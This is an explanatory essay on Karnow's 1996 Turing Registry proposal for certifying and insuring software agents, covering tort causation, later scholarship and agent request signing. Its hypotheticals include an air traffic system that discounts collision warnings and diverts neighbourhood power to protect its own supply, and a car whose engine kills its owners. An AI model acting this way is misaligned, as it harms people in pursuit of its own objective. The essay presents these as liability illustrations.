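# Karnow's Turing Registry: certifying and insuring intelligent agents instead of assigning fault

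## The 1996 article and the law it addresses

The Turing Registry is a proposed body for certifying intelligent agents, meaning programs that start at one site, run at others, work with other programs and make decisions without instruction. It would charge each agent's developer a premium that rose with the agent's risk. When a certified agent helped cause damage, the Registry would pay the victim without determining who was at fault.

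Curtis Karnow's *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996), a 58-page article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, proposes the Turing Registry near its end. Most of the article argues that American courts would be unable to deal with the accidents that intelligent agents cause. The rules on compensation require a court to identify a responsible cause, and Karnow thought there would be none in a large network of cooperating programs. He took the Registry's name from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), so it is indirectly named after Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the formal design of the computer in 1936.

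Karnow had been a federal prosecutor, in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania according to Leonardo's *Curtis Karnow*, and by 1996 he was a partner in a San Francisco firm that specialised in intellectual property and computer law. One of his clients was Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy. Karnow summarised the article on 5 August 1995 at DEF CON III, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The organisers had announced it in Phrack's *DEFCon Information* (1995) as a talk on legal liability for the actions of intelligent agents. He later became a judge of the San Francisco Superior Court and has since retired, according to the American Law Institute's *The Hon. Curtis E.A. Karnow*.

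### From expert systems to travelling programs

Karnow ranked programs by how much they do on their own. He ranked word processors and spell checkers lowest, since they act only on command. The next class includes expert systems, which apply a specialist's recorded rules to a well-defined kind of case, and trained neural networks. People train such a network by showing it examples labeled with the right answers, such as pictures of healthy and diseased organs. The network adjusts the weights on its internal connections until its output matches the answers often enough. The trainers then fix the weights and give it new pictures. Companies had already tried such networks on mortgage insurance and sonar.

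Karnow saw no legal problem in this. The operator of a neural network may not know how it works inside, but does know what it is for. Someone who uses a program for diagnosing car engines to interpret a patient's symptoms has misused it, and the patient knows whom to sue. If the user did nothing wrong, responsibility can be traced to the programmers or the trainers. The system runs on one identifiable machine, uses data that people have prepared for it, and does not work outside its one task.

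That classification now looks odd, because Karnow put neural networks among the tame systems and today's language models are built from them. But he drew the line according to whether a system stays in one place and does one job, rather than by programming technique.

Karnow worried about software that travels between computers. A user writes a program on a local computer, and the network carries it in packets to another machine, which reassembles and runs it. Two products of the time made this practical. Telescript, from General Magic, was a language for sending agents across networks. AT&T planned to use it for an e-mail service in which the sender would type a phone number and an agent would find the matching address and deliver the message. Java, from Sun Microsystems, let small programs called applets download themselves from the internet and run on any machine, whatever its operating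 system. Users had already found that applets could create security holes by interacting with web browsers in unexpected ways.

Karnow's simplest example of where intelligent agents were heading is a travel program with access to its owner's phone records and calendar. It detects several calls to the 213 area code and a trip planned for the following Friday, then books a suitable flight and perhaps a hotel room without being asked. Much of his later argument relies on a more ambitious example, an imaginary air traffic control system called Alef.

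Karnow called an agent intelligent if it could find other agents and work with them toward a larger goal, so that the whole group seemed to do what a thinking person does. He set aside the question of whether programs think or have purposes. He expected users not to know where their agents were running or alongside which other agents, and he thought this ignorance was the point of having agents. People would hand over the work because the networks had become too complicated for them to manage.

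### The five forecasts

Karnow admitted that no agent ensemble of the kind he imagined was yet in operation. His legal argument therefore rests on five forecasts:

1. People will employ intelligent agents for their judgment and creativity.
2. The agents will make decisions.
3. The decisions will come from an agent ensemble, a changing group of agents, written by different people and running on different machines, that together produce one result.
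4. The programs in the ensemble will be polymorphic. Their code, data or make-up will keep changing, which makes them hard to identify over time.
5. Some of the decisions will be pathological, which is to say unpredictable and also destructive in ways that nobody intended.

The first three were extrapolations from products already on sale or in development. For the fourth, Karnow cited ordinary desktop software. Several internet programs for Windows relied on one shared file of networking functions. When a user installed Microsoft's own internet package, the installer renamed that file and replaced it with a different one, and the rival programs stopped working even though their own code had not changed. Karnow concluded that what we call "a program" is a convenient fiction for a shifting collection of code and data, much of which other programs share.

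Karnow based the fifth forecast on the work of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whose experimental programs solved small puzzles by analogy. These programs had no central part directing the rest. Many small fragments of code made partly random choices, and an answer emerged from their interaction. Over repeated runs, the programs mostly gave sensible answers and very occasionally gave bizarre ones. Hofstadter thought a program capable of insight had to risk bizarre answers, since one that could never follow a crazy path would also miss clever ones. Karnow inferred that pathological decisions are inherent in intelligent programs and certain to happen in the long run.

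Karnow's argument depends most on this forecast, which is also the least secure. A strange answer to a letter puzzle harms nobody. To predict damage, Karnow had to assume that commercial agents would resemble Hofstadter's programs and that people would connect them to important systems such as power grids and aircraft. The second assumption, at least, was reasonable, because he could already cite the New York Stock Exchange, the telephone network and Airbus airliners as places where software made consequential decisions.

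### How tort law picks a cause

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money. Most tort claims rest on fault liability, which requires people to pay for harm they cause by acting carelessly or wrongly. Its main form is negligence, in which the defendant owed the victim reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused an injury. Under strict liability, defendants must pay for harm they caused even if they were not careless. The standard example is a company that sells a defective product.

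Strict liability removes the question of carelessness, but Karnow pointed out that it still requires a factual link between the defendant's act and the injury. The requirement is stricter for defective products, where the defect must have "actually and proximately caused the injury", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*. In *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013), Karnow later judged that the people and companies that sell or use autonomous robots would probably not be liable under either negligence or strict liability.

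The two adverbs in that list refer to two separate tests. A cause in fact is an event without which the harm would not have happened. If a drunk driver hits a pedestrian, the causes in fact include the driver's drinking, the bartender's decision to keep serving, and the existence of the road. This test includes far too many causes, so a court needs some way to narrow them down.

To illustrate the difficulty, Karnow describes a factory that burns down after somebody lights a match. The match and the person who lit it seem to be the obvious cause. But suppose that the factory tests matches, and for years its workers have struck billions of them in a fireproof room full of inert gas. One day, oxygen leaks in by mistake and the place explodes. The match and the oxygen are both present, as in the first case, but most people would now call the leak the cause. They might also name the supplier of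 the gas, the architect, the owner who chose to run so dangerous a plant, or the officials who knew of it and did nothing. Nothing in the chemistry makes one of these answers more correct than the others. A court chooses among them by asking whose conduct the law should discourage and who ought to bear the loss.

The proximate cause is the cause that the court selects. The main test, reasonable foreseeability, is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place should have expected this type of harm. The defendant's actual expectations do not matter, and a general sense that something might go wrong is not enough.

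Foreseeability also determines whether a defendant is liable when a later event comes between the defendant's act and the injury. For example, a contractor lays a weak foundation, an earthquake shakes the building, and a loose brick kills a passer-by. The contractor is liable unless the court thinks the earthquake was too unlikely for a reasonable builder to have allowed for it, in which case the earthquake is a superseding cause. A person's act can also be a superseding cause. In a District of Columbia case that Karnow cites, a computer manufacturer's negligence allowed an error that let a criminal out of prison early, and the criminal then assaulted someone. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable because the assault was only remotely foreseeable.

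Judges disagree about what is foreseeable, and their views change. Bars were once not liable when customers drove away drunk and hurt someone, and landlords were once not liable for rapes on their premises, but now both sometimes are. Karnow called reasonable foreseeability "a moving target" that shifts with public policy and with what people believe about technology. If judges have extended foreseeability to cover bars and landlords, they could also extend it to cover the developers of agents, particularly after the first few well-publicised accidents. Karnow needs to explain why this would fail for agents.

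### When nobody can say who did it

California courts had already heard cases in which victims could not prove which defendant had hurt them, and Karnow seriously considered two of the decisions as possible solutions.

In the first case, Charles Summers went quail hunting in November 1945 with Harold Tice and a man named Simonson. Tice flushed a bird that flew up between the hunters, and both companions fired toward Summers from 75 yards away, although they could see where he was. One pellet of bird shot hit him in the eye and another in the lip. (Karnow describes a single bullet wounding him.) Nobody could establish whose gun had fired the pellet that hit his eye. Under the ordinary rule, Summers would have lost against both men because he could not prove his case against either. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), Justice Carter ruled for the California Supreme Court that each shooter was liable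 for the whole damage unless he could clear himself. Carter reasoned that both men had been negligent and had unfairly left Summers to show which of them had hit him. He added that defendants are usually better placed than the victim to find out what happened.

The second case concerned DES, a drug that doctors had given to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell and Maureen Rogers alleged that their mothers' use of it had given them cancer, but they could not identify the company that had made the pills, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Justice Mosk wrote for a four-to-three majority that made each manufacturer liable for damages in proportion to its share of the market.

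Karnow insisted that both decisions kept the causation requirement. They moved the burden of proof from the victim to the defendants, but a defendant could still win by proving that its gun or its pills were not responsible. A law review note, *California Expands Tort Liability Under the Novel "Market Share" Theory*, instead describes the *Sindell* court as having eliminated the requirement. Karnow's reading describes the doctrine more accurately, because defendants could still disprove causation. In practice, though, the note is partly right, because a company that has lost its old sales records may well have to pay for harm it did not cause.

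The disagreement hardly matters for intelligent agents, because both rulings depended on facts that an agent ensemble would lack. In *Summers*, both defendants had been careless. In *Sindell*, the companies had sold an interchangeable product, and their market shares could at least be estimated. Karnow cites California decisions that declined to extend either rule to asbestos makers, in one case because asbestos products are not interchangeable. Courts that would not apply these rules to a known list of asbestos companies seem unlikely to apply them to programs that join and leave an ensemble from one moment to the next, and whose programmers may all have taken reasonable care.

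Insurance alone does not solve this problem. First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses, as when a fire policy pays the owner of a burnt house. Third-party, or liability, insurance covers harm the policyholder does to others, but it normally pays only when the victim has a good tort claim against the policyholder. A victim who cannot prove causation in court therefore has no better claim on the insurer than on the policyholder.

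## The argument that no one can be found at fault

Karnow's reasons for thinking that tort law would fail for agents come down to four premises:

1. Agents are useful only if they are free to make mistakes. Fixed limits strict enough to prevent the mistakes would also make the agents useless.
2. Nobody can find the mistakes beforehand by testing.
3. A mistake that nobody could foresee is a superseding cause, like a freak storm, so it frees the people who built and used the agents.
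4. The causes inside an agent ensemble are too many and too short-lived for a court to sort, and blaming the programs themselves would help nobody.

If all four hold, an injured person has nobody to sue. The claims about engineering have held up better than the claims about law.

### Alef

Alef, Karnow's imaginary air traffic control system, has no central program. Its agents run on hundreds or thousands of aircraft, on airport vehicles, in satellites and in control towers. Aircraft and radar manufacturers wrote some of them, pilots wrote others for their own planes, and Alef generates new ones as needed. Agents join and leave all the time. Alef takes in radar, weather data and pilots' voices, and it may send the same flight by different routes on different days. In an emergency it can fly an aircraft itself.

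Alef goes wrong when it applies a bad analogy. When a plane loses height suddenly in a near miss, Alef classifies the drop as a fuel problem. Collision warnings usually sound long before a collision is close, so Alef learns to discount them and routes planes nearer to obstacles. To protect its own power supply, it diverts electricity from the surrounding homes. It can also lose contact with a plane at a moment that turns out to be critical, because its agents are competing for memory.

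### Freedom to err

Karnow accepted that engineers could fix each of these faults once they knew about it, for example by forbidding Alef to reduce the distance between aircraft or to touch the power supply. He called such fixed limits on a system's decisions or actions "global controls" and thought they would defeat the purpose of having Alef. Hofstadter's programs find their own analogies, and a designer who rules some out in advance replaces the system's judgment with his own, formed before he had the facts. Karnow also pointed out that designers do not know which limits to set until something has gone wrong.

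The objection about judgment is overstated. Karnow conceded that global controls are a matter of degree, and a minimum distance between aircraft would barely limit Alef's judgment, since it would still choose the routes, runways and altitudes. Java also had global controls, which restricted what an applet could do on the machine that received it. Karnow noted this in a footnote and still expected Java to become the standard language for such programs. His point about ignorance is stronger, because people are unlikely to think of a rule against taking power from homes until a program has caused a blackout.

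Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, accepts much of the engineering account but denies that it excuses anyone. An engineer designing a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the beans come from. Abungu calls such decisions abstraction choices, building on work by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and two colleagues. AI developers make them too when they choose transformers, the large neural networks behind today's language models, over decision trees or rule-based systems that people can follow, because transformers are more accurate. When they use reinforcement learning, they specify a reward but not how the model should earn it. Abungu thinks courts should not excuse developers for unpredictability that results from their own choices. He adds that developers cannot defend themselves by saying that every company builds AI this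 way, because courts have often found a whole industry's custom to be careless.

Karnow could agree with most of this. He also thought people would build unpredictable agents on purpose, because predictable ones would do less. But if so, whoever puts Alef into service has chosen to expose passengers to inevitable errors in return for a benefit, and it is hard to see why the passengers should bear the losses.

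Abungu does not show that the decision to install Alef is careless. If Alef prevents more collisions than human controllers do, installing it may be reasonable, and negligence law requires only reasonable care. His argument about who should bear the cost supports strict liability at least as well as it supports his proposed changes to negligence law.

### What testing can show

Karnow took his argument about testing from Lauren Wiener's book *Digital Woes* (1993). Suppose a program has twenty commands, which can run in any order and repeat. There are 20 sequences of one command, 20 × 20 = 400 sequences of two, and 8,000 of three. For sequences of ten commands, the number is

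20^10 = 10,240,000,000,000

or about 10 trillion. At one second per test, running them all would take roughly 300,000 years. After fixing a bug, the tester might have to start again, because the fix has changed the program.

Karnow's figure of 300,000 years understates his case. He gave it as the time needed to test a program of "between one and twenty commands", but it is correct for sequences of up to ten. Sequences of twenty commands would take about three billion billion years. He also let the commands repeat any number of times, so there is no longest sequence.

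Engineers can test most physical things without trying every case. For example, a beam that holds ten tons will also hold nine. Software can't be tested this way, because it fails when particular events coincide, not when the load gets too high. In the summer of 1991, a change to three lines of code in a telecommunications program cut off telephone service in California and much of the Eastern seaboard. Alef would be even harder to test, because agents that the tester has never seen will join it later.

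Nobody can find every error in advance, but testing is still informative. Suppose Alef brings planes dangerously close in forty of a million simulated approaches. The tester then knows roughly how often this will happen, though not when or why. Karnow needs such estimates to be possible, because his Registry would use them to set premiums. But a developer who knows this rate can hardly claim in court that a collision was unexpected.

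### Errors as freak storms

Karnow's legal argument misapplies the test of foreseeability. He correctly stated that defendants are liable if they should have foreseen the type of harm that happened. But he then concluded that courts should treat Alef's errors as superseding causes because its "specific pathological judgment calls" are not reasonably foreseeable, which tests whether the specific error was foreseeable rather than the type of harm. Anyone could have foreseen that an error in an air traffic system might make two planes collide, even if nobody could have foreseen that Alef would mistake this near miss for a fuel problem that day.

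Karnow's comparisons have the same weakness. He cited a California decision that McDonald's was not liable for an unforeseeable mass murder at one of its restaurants. Mass murder is not an ordinary risk of selling hamburgers, whereas preventing collisions is the main reason to have air traffic control.

He also described a disk controller that corrupted data under IBM's OS/2 operating system, and said that no reasonable person would have predicted the cause. But according to a report he quoted in a footnote, someone had discovered the flaw in 1994, and a software patch had corrected it until the latest version of OS/2 disabled the patch. The corruption therefore looks like a known hazard that someone failed to check for.

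Some case law supports Karnow, because courts do not always describe the harm so broadly. *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2020) compares two British decisions about burns. In one of them, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a worker had left a manhole open with warning lamps beside it. Children dropped the lamps into the hole and set off an explosion. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns were an obvious danger, so the House of Lords held the defendant liable.

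In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cement cover fell into a cauldron of molten liquid. The employer should have guarded against a splash, but the liquid exploded instead, and the Court of Appeal held that the resulting burns were outside the risk the employer had negligently created. A court that followed *Hughes* would describe the risk of using Alef as a collision, and the victims would overcome this obstacle, while a court that followed *Doughty* could describe it as a collision caused by a particular kind of error, and the victims would lose. Huberman thinks both approaches may be plausible.

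Several recent writers favour the broad description. Gabriel Weil, whose work Abungu discusses, would hold developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks tort law needs targeted refinements for AI, not an overhaul. According to Abungu, he too would ask only whether the category of harm was foreseeable. Herbosch compares the difficulty of proving what an AI system caused to the same difficulty in medical malpractice cases, which courts have found ways to decide even though it is often uncertain how much the treatment affected the patient's recovery.

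Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that courts can already resolve very complicated accidents by inference, and that calls to upend liability law are unnecessary. The title plays on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from the accident. Planes do not normally collide when everyone takes care, so a collision is some evidence that someone was careless. But the doctrine traditionally requires that the defendants controlled whatever might have caused the injury. That requirement is much easier to meet for a robot car from a single company than for Alef.

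Abungu would keep the test for proximate cause, since juries apply it to the facts of each case and he thinks they treat both sides fairly. He sees the main obstacle earlier, when the judge decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. Courts in some states, such as New York, examine foreseeability closely at that stage.

He imagines a hospital's scheduling agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer argues that nobody could have anticipated this failure, and the judge dismisses the case before a jury hears it. Under Abungu's rule, the judge would treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable when deciding whether there was a duty of care. This would get Alef's victims to a jury, but the jury could still accept Karnow's comparison with the storm.

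Other scholars share Karnow's doubts. In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, Rachum-Twaig (2020) describes the actions of AI-based robots as "almost inherently unforeseeable" and considers both negligence and product liability inadequate for them. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reported a harder example than a collision, from the law professor Ryan Calo. A hybrid car learns that it runs most efficiently if it starts each day with a full battery. One night its owners forget to plug it in, so it runs its petrol engine in the garage to charge the battery, and the fumes kill the family. Calo expected tort law to have great difficulty with such behaviour because the injury has to be foreseeable.

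Even here, the type of harm is familiar. People have long known that engine fumes in a closed garage can kill, and the new part is how the engine came to be running. Alef's diversion of electricity is a better candidate for a new type of harm, since people do not expect an air traffic system to black out a neighbourhood. But Karnow describes Alef as including agents whose job is to secure priority access to power, and a designer who gives a system that job should foresee that somebody else may go without. Inventing a harm that nobody could have expected in any form is surprisingly difficult, though real agents may cause one.

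In a 2013 paper on autonomous robots, which became a chapter of *Robot Law* (2016), Karnow doubted that negligence or strict liability would apply. He still considered foreseeability central to the problem, and he left out the drones of the time because they were not autonomous in his sense. But he ended the chapter by speculating about how ordinary tort law might come to cover robots' actions, and how its tests might change as a result. This is a more cautious position than he took in 1996, when he called the doctrine of proximate cause "useless" for agent ensembles.

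A victim who wins on foreseeability can still lose the case, because negligence also requires that someone was careless. Karnow asked what any particular person could have done to prevent the injury, short of banning intelligent agents. Alef's designers could have taken some obvious precautions, such as letting pilots override it, setting a minimum distance between aircraft, and keeping it away from the town's electricity. But if they did all this and two planes still collided, perhaps nobody was negligent, and the victims would lose whether or not the error counts as a superseding cause. This argument supports Karnow's conclusion better than the one he used.

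### Too many causes to sort

Karnow's last premise is that many agents in the ensemble act at once, rather than setting each other off one at a time. An agent that is central at one moment may be in the background at the next and gone soon afterwards. Karnow concluded from this instability that each agent might be a cause in fact of the crash, but no policy would give a court a reason to select one over the rest.

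Karnow also rejected holding the programs liable, because a program cannot defend itself in court or pay damages. In a 1994 article he had outlined how the law might treat "electronic personalities" as legal persons, but he admitted that this would not help, since the court would still have to decide which of them to blame.

Karnow was right about the programs, but courts usually look for a responsible person, and they can often find one without knowing which piece of code failed. Somebody decided to put Alef in charge of the airspace, somebody runs it, and somebody allowed pilots to add their own agents. Karnow's description of Alef never mentions an operator, but any real air traffic system would have one.

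More than one person can also be liable for the same harm. Karnow himself cited a drowning in which one person failed to supervise the children, another failed to call for help and a third kicked the victim into the water, and he noted that any or all of them might be liable.

Karnow's argument is strongest for open networks, so his travel agent is a better example for this premise than Alef. The travel agent moves through airline and hotel systems and deals with programs written by strangers, and nobody is in charge of the whole. If such a group of agents scrambles an airline's database, the airline may be unable to identify anyone who had authority over what happened, and each programmer can truthfully say that his agent worked properly by itself.

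### Whether strict liability avoids the problem

Strict liability seems to avoid most of the argument. If the operator of Alef must pay for collisions however careful it was, the victims need not show that anyone should have limited Alef more tightly, tested it longer or predicted the error. Foreseeability still matters to some extent because, as Huberman explains, strict liability applies only to the kind of harm that makes the activity exceptionally dangerous. Collisions would easily qualify, but a blackout might not.

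Strict liability can help when the evidence is gone. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), which Huberman quotes, the Supreme Court of Washington imposed it on the transport of gasoline, partly because an explosion is likely to destroy the proof of what caused it. A judge could apply the same reasoning to an ensemble whose agents have changed or vanished by the time anyone investigates. But in *Siegler* there was no doubt whose gasoline had exploded. Karnow was right that strict liability still requires cause in fact. His Registry requires it too, since it would pay only if a certified agent had been involved.

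The European Union has partly eased that burden. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, come close to Abungu's answer to Karnow by adding that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

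Under the directive, victims must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, a court must presume whichever of these the victim shows to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover full compensation from any one of them.

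A passenger injured by a commercial version of Alef would therefore have a much better claim than Karnow imagined, though not a certain one. A manufacturer is not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, except in member states that have opted out of this defence. A manufacturer could try to support the defence with Karnow's argument about testing.

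The directive also covers only certain losses suffered by individuals, such as injury and damage to private property, so an airline could not use it to recover the cost of a scrambled database. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which might include some of the agents that pilots write for themselves. And a victim who cannot show whose agents did the damage still has no manufacturer to sue.

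## How the Registry would certify agents and pay for harm

The Turing Registry would pay for harm involving any agent it had certified, so victims could claim even if they could not tell whose agents did the damage. Karnow thought this risk was insurable. Life insurers set premiums even though they cannot predict who will die next year.

Karnow's Registry would let developers build agents as intelligent as they liked if they paid for the risk. Its name suggests something stricter, because the Turing Police in *Neuromancer* monitor artificial intelligences to stop them from becoming too powerful or self-aware, as LitCharts' *Turing Police* explains.

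### From submission to payment

Karnow illustrated the procedure with his travel program. The developer submits it to the Registry, which tries to establish whether it is likely to interact with agents outside the travel business, whether it contains a virus, whether it responds to remote instructions, and how quickly it cancels itself when launched into another network. The Registry also needs to know which decisions the program can make alone and how much supervision it requires.

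Karnow's Registry would charge higher premiums for agents that are more creative, more reactive and able to work in more contexts, qualities he summed up as intelligence. Agents that could interact with power grids or nuclear plant controllers would be especially expensive to certify.

Once the developer paid, the Registry would insert in the agent an encrypted mark that other systems could check. The technology already existed, since Pretty Good Privacy could show that a message came from a particular source. United Airlines and Hilton would then admit only agents that carried the mark. No law would require developers to join, but they would have to if nobody admitted uncertified agents.

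Karnow described this arrangement as "self-fulfilling and self-policing", but it would be hard to start. The first airline to insist on the mark would turn away nearly all the agents that brought it customers. Karnow expected airlines and hotels to be worried enough to insist on it anyway.

The agent might reserve five floors of a hotel over Christmas as a precaution, and the hotel might then claim for its lost bookings. The Registry would pay if a certified agent was a cause in fact of the loss, without inquiring into fault or proximate cause. Karnow applied the same rule to Alef, so the Registry would pay if Alef diverted an aircraft into a mountain.

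The Registry might refuse to pay sites that lacked security, backups or limits on visiting agents. Karnow expected little from the limits, because strict ones would make the agents useless. Backups reduce the damage without restricting the agents. For example, an airline with last night's copy of its database loses a day's bookings instead of all of them.

### Why Karnow rejected ordinary insurance

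Liability insurance pays a victim only if the victim's tort claim succeeds. An airline could instead insure its own database, so it wouldn't have to sue anyone. Karnow thought this would fail too, because even "all risk" policies exclude some risks, and the insurer and the policyholder then argue about which cause of the loss was proximate.

Suppose a policy covers software failures but excludes staff mistakes. An employee gives visiting agents the wrong permissions, and they scramble the database. Under the California approach Karnow cites, the court would look for the predominating cause, but he thought courts could not find one in an agent ensemble.

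This is an objection to the wording of policies more than to insurance. An insurer could sell a policy that covered any loss involving an outside agent, and the Registry would also need some exclusions. A better reason to prefer the Registry is that it charges the developers. If airlines buy the insurance, the potential victims pay for it, and developers save nothing by making their agents safer.

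### Setting the premium

Karnow gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that the Registry certifies 10,000 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a $200,000 loss. The expected losses are

10,000 × 0.001 × $200,000 = $2 million a year.

A premium of $250 per agent brings in $2.5 million, which leaves $500,000 for running costs and reserves.

If the losses are independent, the Registry should expect about ten a year. Its premiums cover twelve, but about one year in five will have more, so it needs savings. With an extra $1.5 million, it could pay for twenty losses in a year and would run short less than once in 500 years.

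But software losses are often not independent. If 2,000 of the agents shared a flaw and all failed in the same week, the losses would come to $400 million, or 160 years of premiums. If such a flaw had a 1% chance of striking each year, it would add $4 million to the expected annual losses, and the premium would have to rise from $250 to at least $650. Even then, the Registry could not pay if the flaw struck before it had collected enough premiums to cover the losses.

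Karnow should have worried more about many agents failing at once, since he had described rival internet programs failing together when an installer replaced one file they shared. His comparison with life insurance holds only if agents' failures are mostly unrelated, as deaths usually are. The problem is probably worse today because many agents run on the same few language models.

Karnow suggested that registries might limit their payments per agent, per site or per event. A limit of $10 million per event would protect the Registry, but if 2,000 victims each lost $200,000, they would get $5,000 each.

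### The limits Karnow conceded

Karnow expected some lawsuits even with the Registry in place. Airlines and hotels might sue it for refusing to pay, and developers might allege an illegal restraint of trade if it refused to certify their agents. He thought most of these would be ordinary contract disputes that courts could handle. A site owner could also still sue a programmer who designed an agent to do damage.

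The lack of coverage for victims outside the network is a bigger gap. If Alef takes electricity from the surrounding homes, the residents have no certified system through which to claim. Karnow thought this would matter less as computer networks spread through the infrastructure. For instance, if the power company's computers had admitted Alef as a certified agent, the Registry would cover the resulting damage.

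This makes compensation depend on an arrangement between Alef and the power company, which the residents have no part in. It also conflicts with another of his suggestions, that the Registry might pay only for "immediate" effects on networks and the machines they directly control. He wanted to exclude remote losses, such as a fall in the share price of a company that makes radar parts. But courts use proximate cause largely to decide which effects are too remote. A contract helps by drawing the line in advance, though people will still argue about cases near it.

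Karnow admitted that rating software would be difficult. The Registry would only have to estimate how likely an agent was to behave dangerously over the long run, not show that it was reliable. He left the method to engineers. A new registry would have no record of past losses to base its estimates on, and the agents might change before it had collected one.

### Tagging messages instead of programs

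A mark inside the agent may also fail because polymorphic agents copy themselves and send pieces of themselves to run on other computers, which may be unable to tell whether a piece came from a certified agent. Karnow compared certifying software to tagging wild animals and concluded that it would not work.

Karnow's solution was for the Registry to certify only programs that required an encrypted tag on every message. Other computers would reject messages without one. They would not need to identify which program had sent a message, or determine where that program began and ended.

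Karnow took the idea of an unchanging tag from biological viruses, which mutate enough to escape the immune system while part of their genetic sequence stays the same. An agent could likewise change everything except its tag. He acknowledged that checking every message might be expensive, but he only wanted to show that certification was possible.

The tag lets others recognize a certified agent, but it doesn't ensure that the premium matches the agent's current risk. An agent that has rewritten itself since the Registry examined it can keep sending valid tags while its developer pays a premium based on the earlier version. The Registry would have to re-examine agents regularly or charge more for those that can change a lot.

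### Signed agents in 2026

Some agents now send messages with tags of roughly this kind. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a draft standard for signing the requests that automated programs send to websites. The agent's provider keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address, so the website can fetch the public key and check the signature. As in Karnow's design, the program can change completely without affecting the tag.

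According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the company's cloud browser signs its requests this way, and Cloudflare and Akamai, which screen traffic for websites, verify the signatures automatically. At launch the browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, so it could not have done the job of Karnow's travel program. But Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard have built systems on the same foundation that let agents make purchases.

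*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only one of the 30 agents it examined, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Google has since begun signing some of its agent's requests.

The signatures identify a sender but do not guarantee its conduct. Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Under their standard, nobody inspects the agent or promises to pay for damage. A registry could do both and publish a list of the addresses whose agents it had insured. Airlines could then check this list along with the signature.

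The Registry would first have to decide what it was insuring. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that engineers at a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. Flanagan also asks what a website needs to know about a subagent that another agent has created.

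*AI Identity* (2026) describes a shift toward treating agents as short-lived and replaceable, and cryptographically tying each one to the person or organisation it acts for. A registry could do the same and insure the company behind the agents, since a company is much easier to recognise from year to year than a program that keeps changing.

Karnow's gate also requires websites to detect uncertified agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, warns that some agents work inside the customer's own browser and may be indistinguishable from the customer. A hotel website that tries to exclude uncertified agents could therefore admit many of them by accident, unless it also checked human customers.

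### Whether anyone could prove involvement

The Registry would pay only if a certified agent was a cause in fact of the harm. This is compatible with Karnow's argument that nobody can sort out the causes inside an agent ensemble. He meant that a court would have no basis for selecting one cause as the responsible one, but he still thought it possible to know that agents were among the causes. The Registry's task would be easier than a court's because it would not have to identify the particular agent. Message tags would help, since a hotel could log the tagged messages that had changed its bookings.

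A log may not be enough, however. Suppose that three agents each send an instruction that would erase a database on its own. The database would still have been lost if any one of them had not acted, so by the usual test none of the three is a cause in fact. The Registry could ask instead whether the loss would have happened if none of its agents had acted. But if one of the three was uncertified, the answer would be yes and the Registry would owe nothing, so it would need a special rule for such cases.

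A more expensive problem is that the test is too easy to satisfy. Suppose Alef sends a plane over some hills, a badly maintained engine fails, and the plane crashes where it could have landed safely on another route. Alef's choice of route is a cause in fact. A court would probably blame the mechanic, but the Registry has given up the doctrine that would let it do the same. As agents take over more work, they will be among the causes of most accidents, and the premiums will have to cover accidents that were mainly somebody else's fault. Ordinary insurers often recover such payments by suing the person at fault, but Karnow did not say whether the Registry could.

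Paying claims without investigating them also makes it harder to set premiums, because the Registry needs to know which agents are dangerous, though it could learn this from accident statistics. If one program is present at ten times as many accidents as similar programs doing similar work, the Registry can charge its developer more without knowing exactly what happened in any of them. This would require tags that distinguish one agent from another and data from many accidents.

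### Whether to charge for intelligence

Karnow thought that intelligence made agents useful, but he wanted developers to pay higher premiums for more intelligent agents. These premiums need not discourage useful agents. If an agent earns $1,000 a year and is expected to cause $200 of damage, its developer can pay a $250 premium and still profit. Premiums would rightly make it too expensive to run an agent that causes more damage than it is worth.

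Intelligence is a poor measure of risk. A simple program with access to a power grid could do more harm than a more intelligent one that only books hotels. A more capable agent may also make fewer mistakes. If Alef became better at recognising near misses, Karnow's formula could raise its premium even though its expected losses had fallen, and developers would have a reason to keep it less capable.

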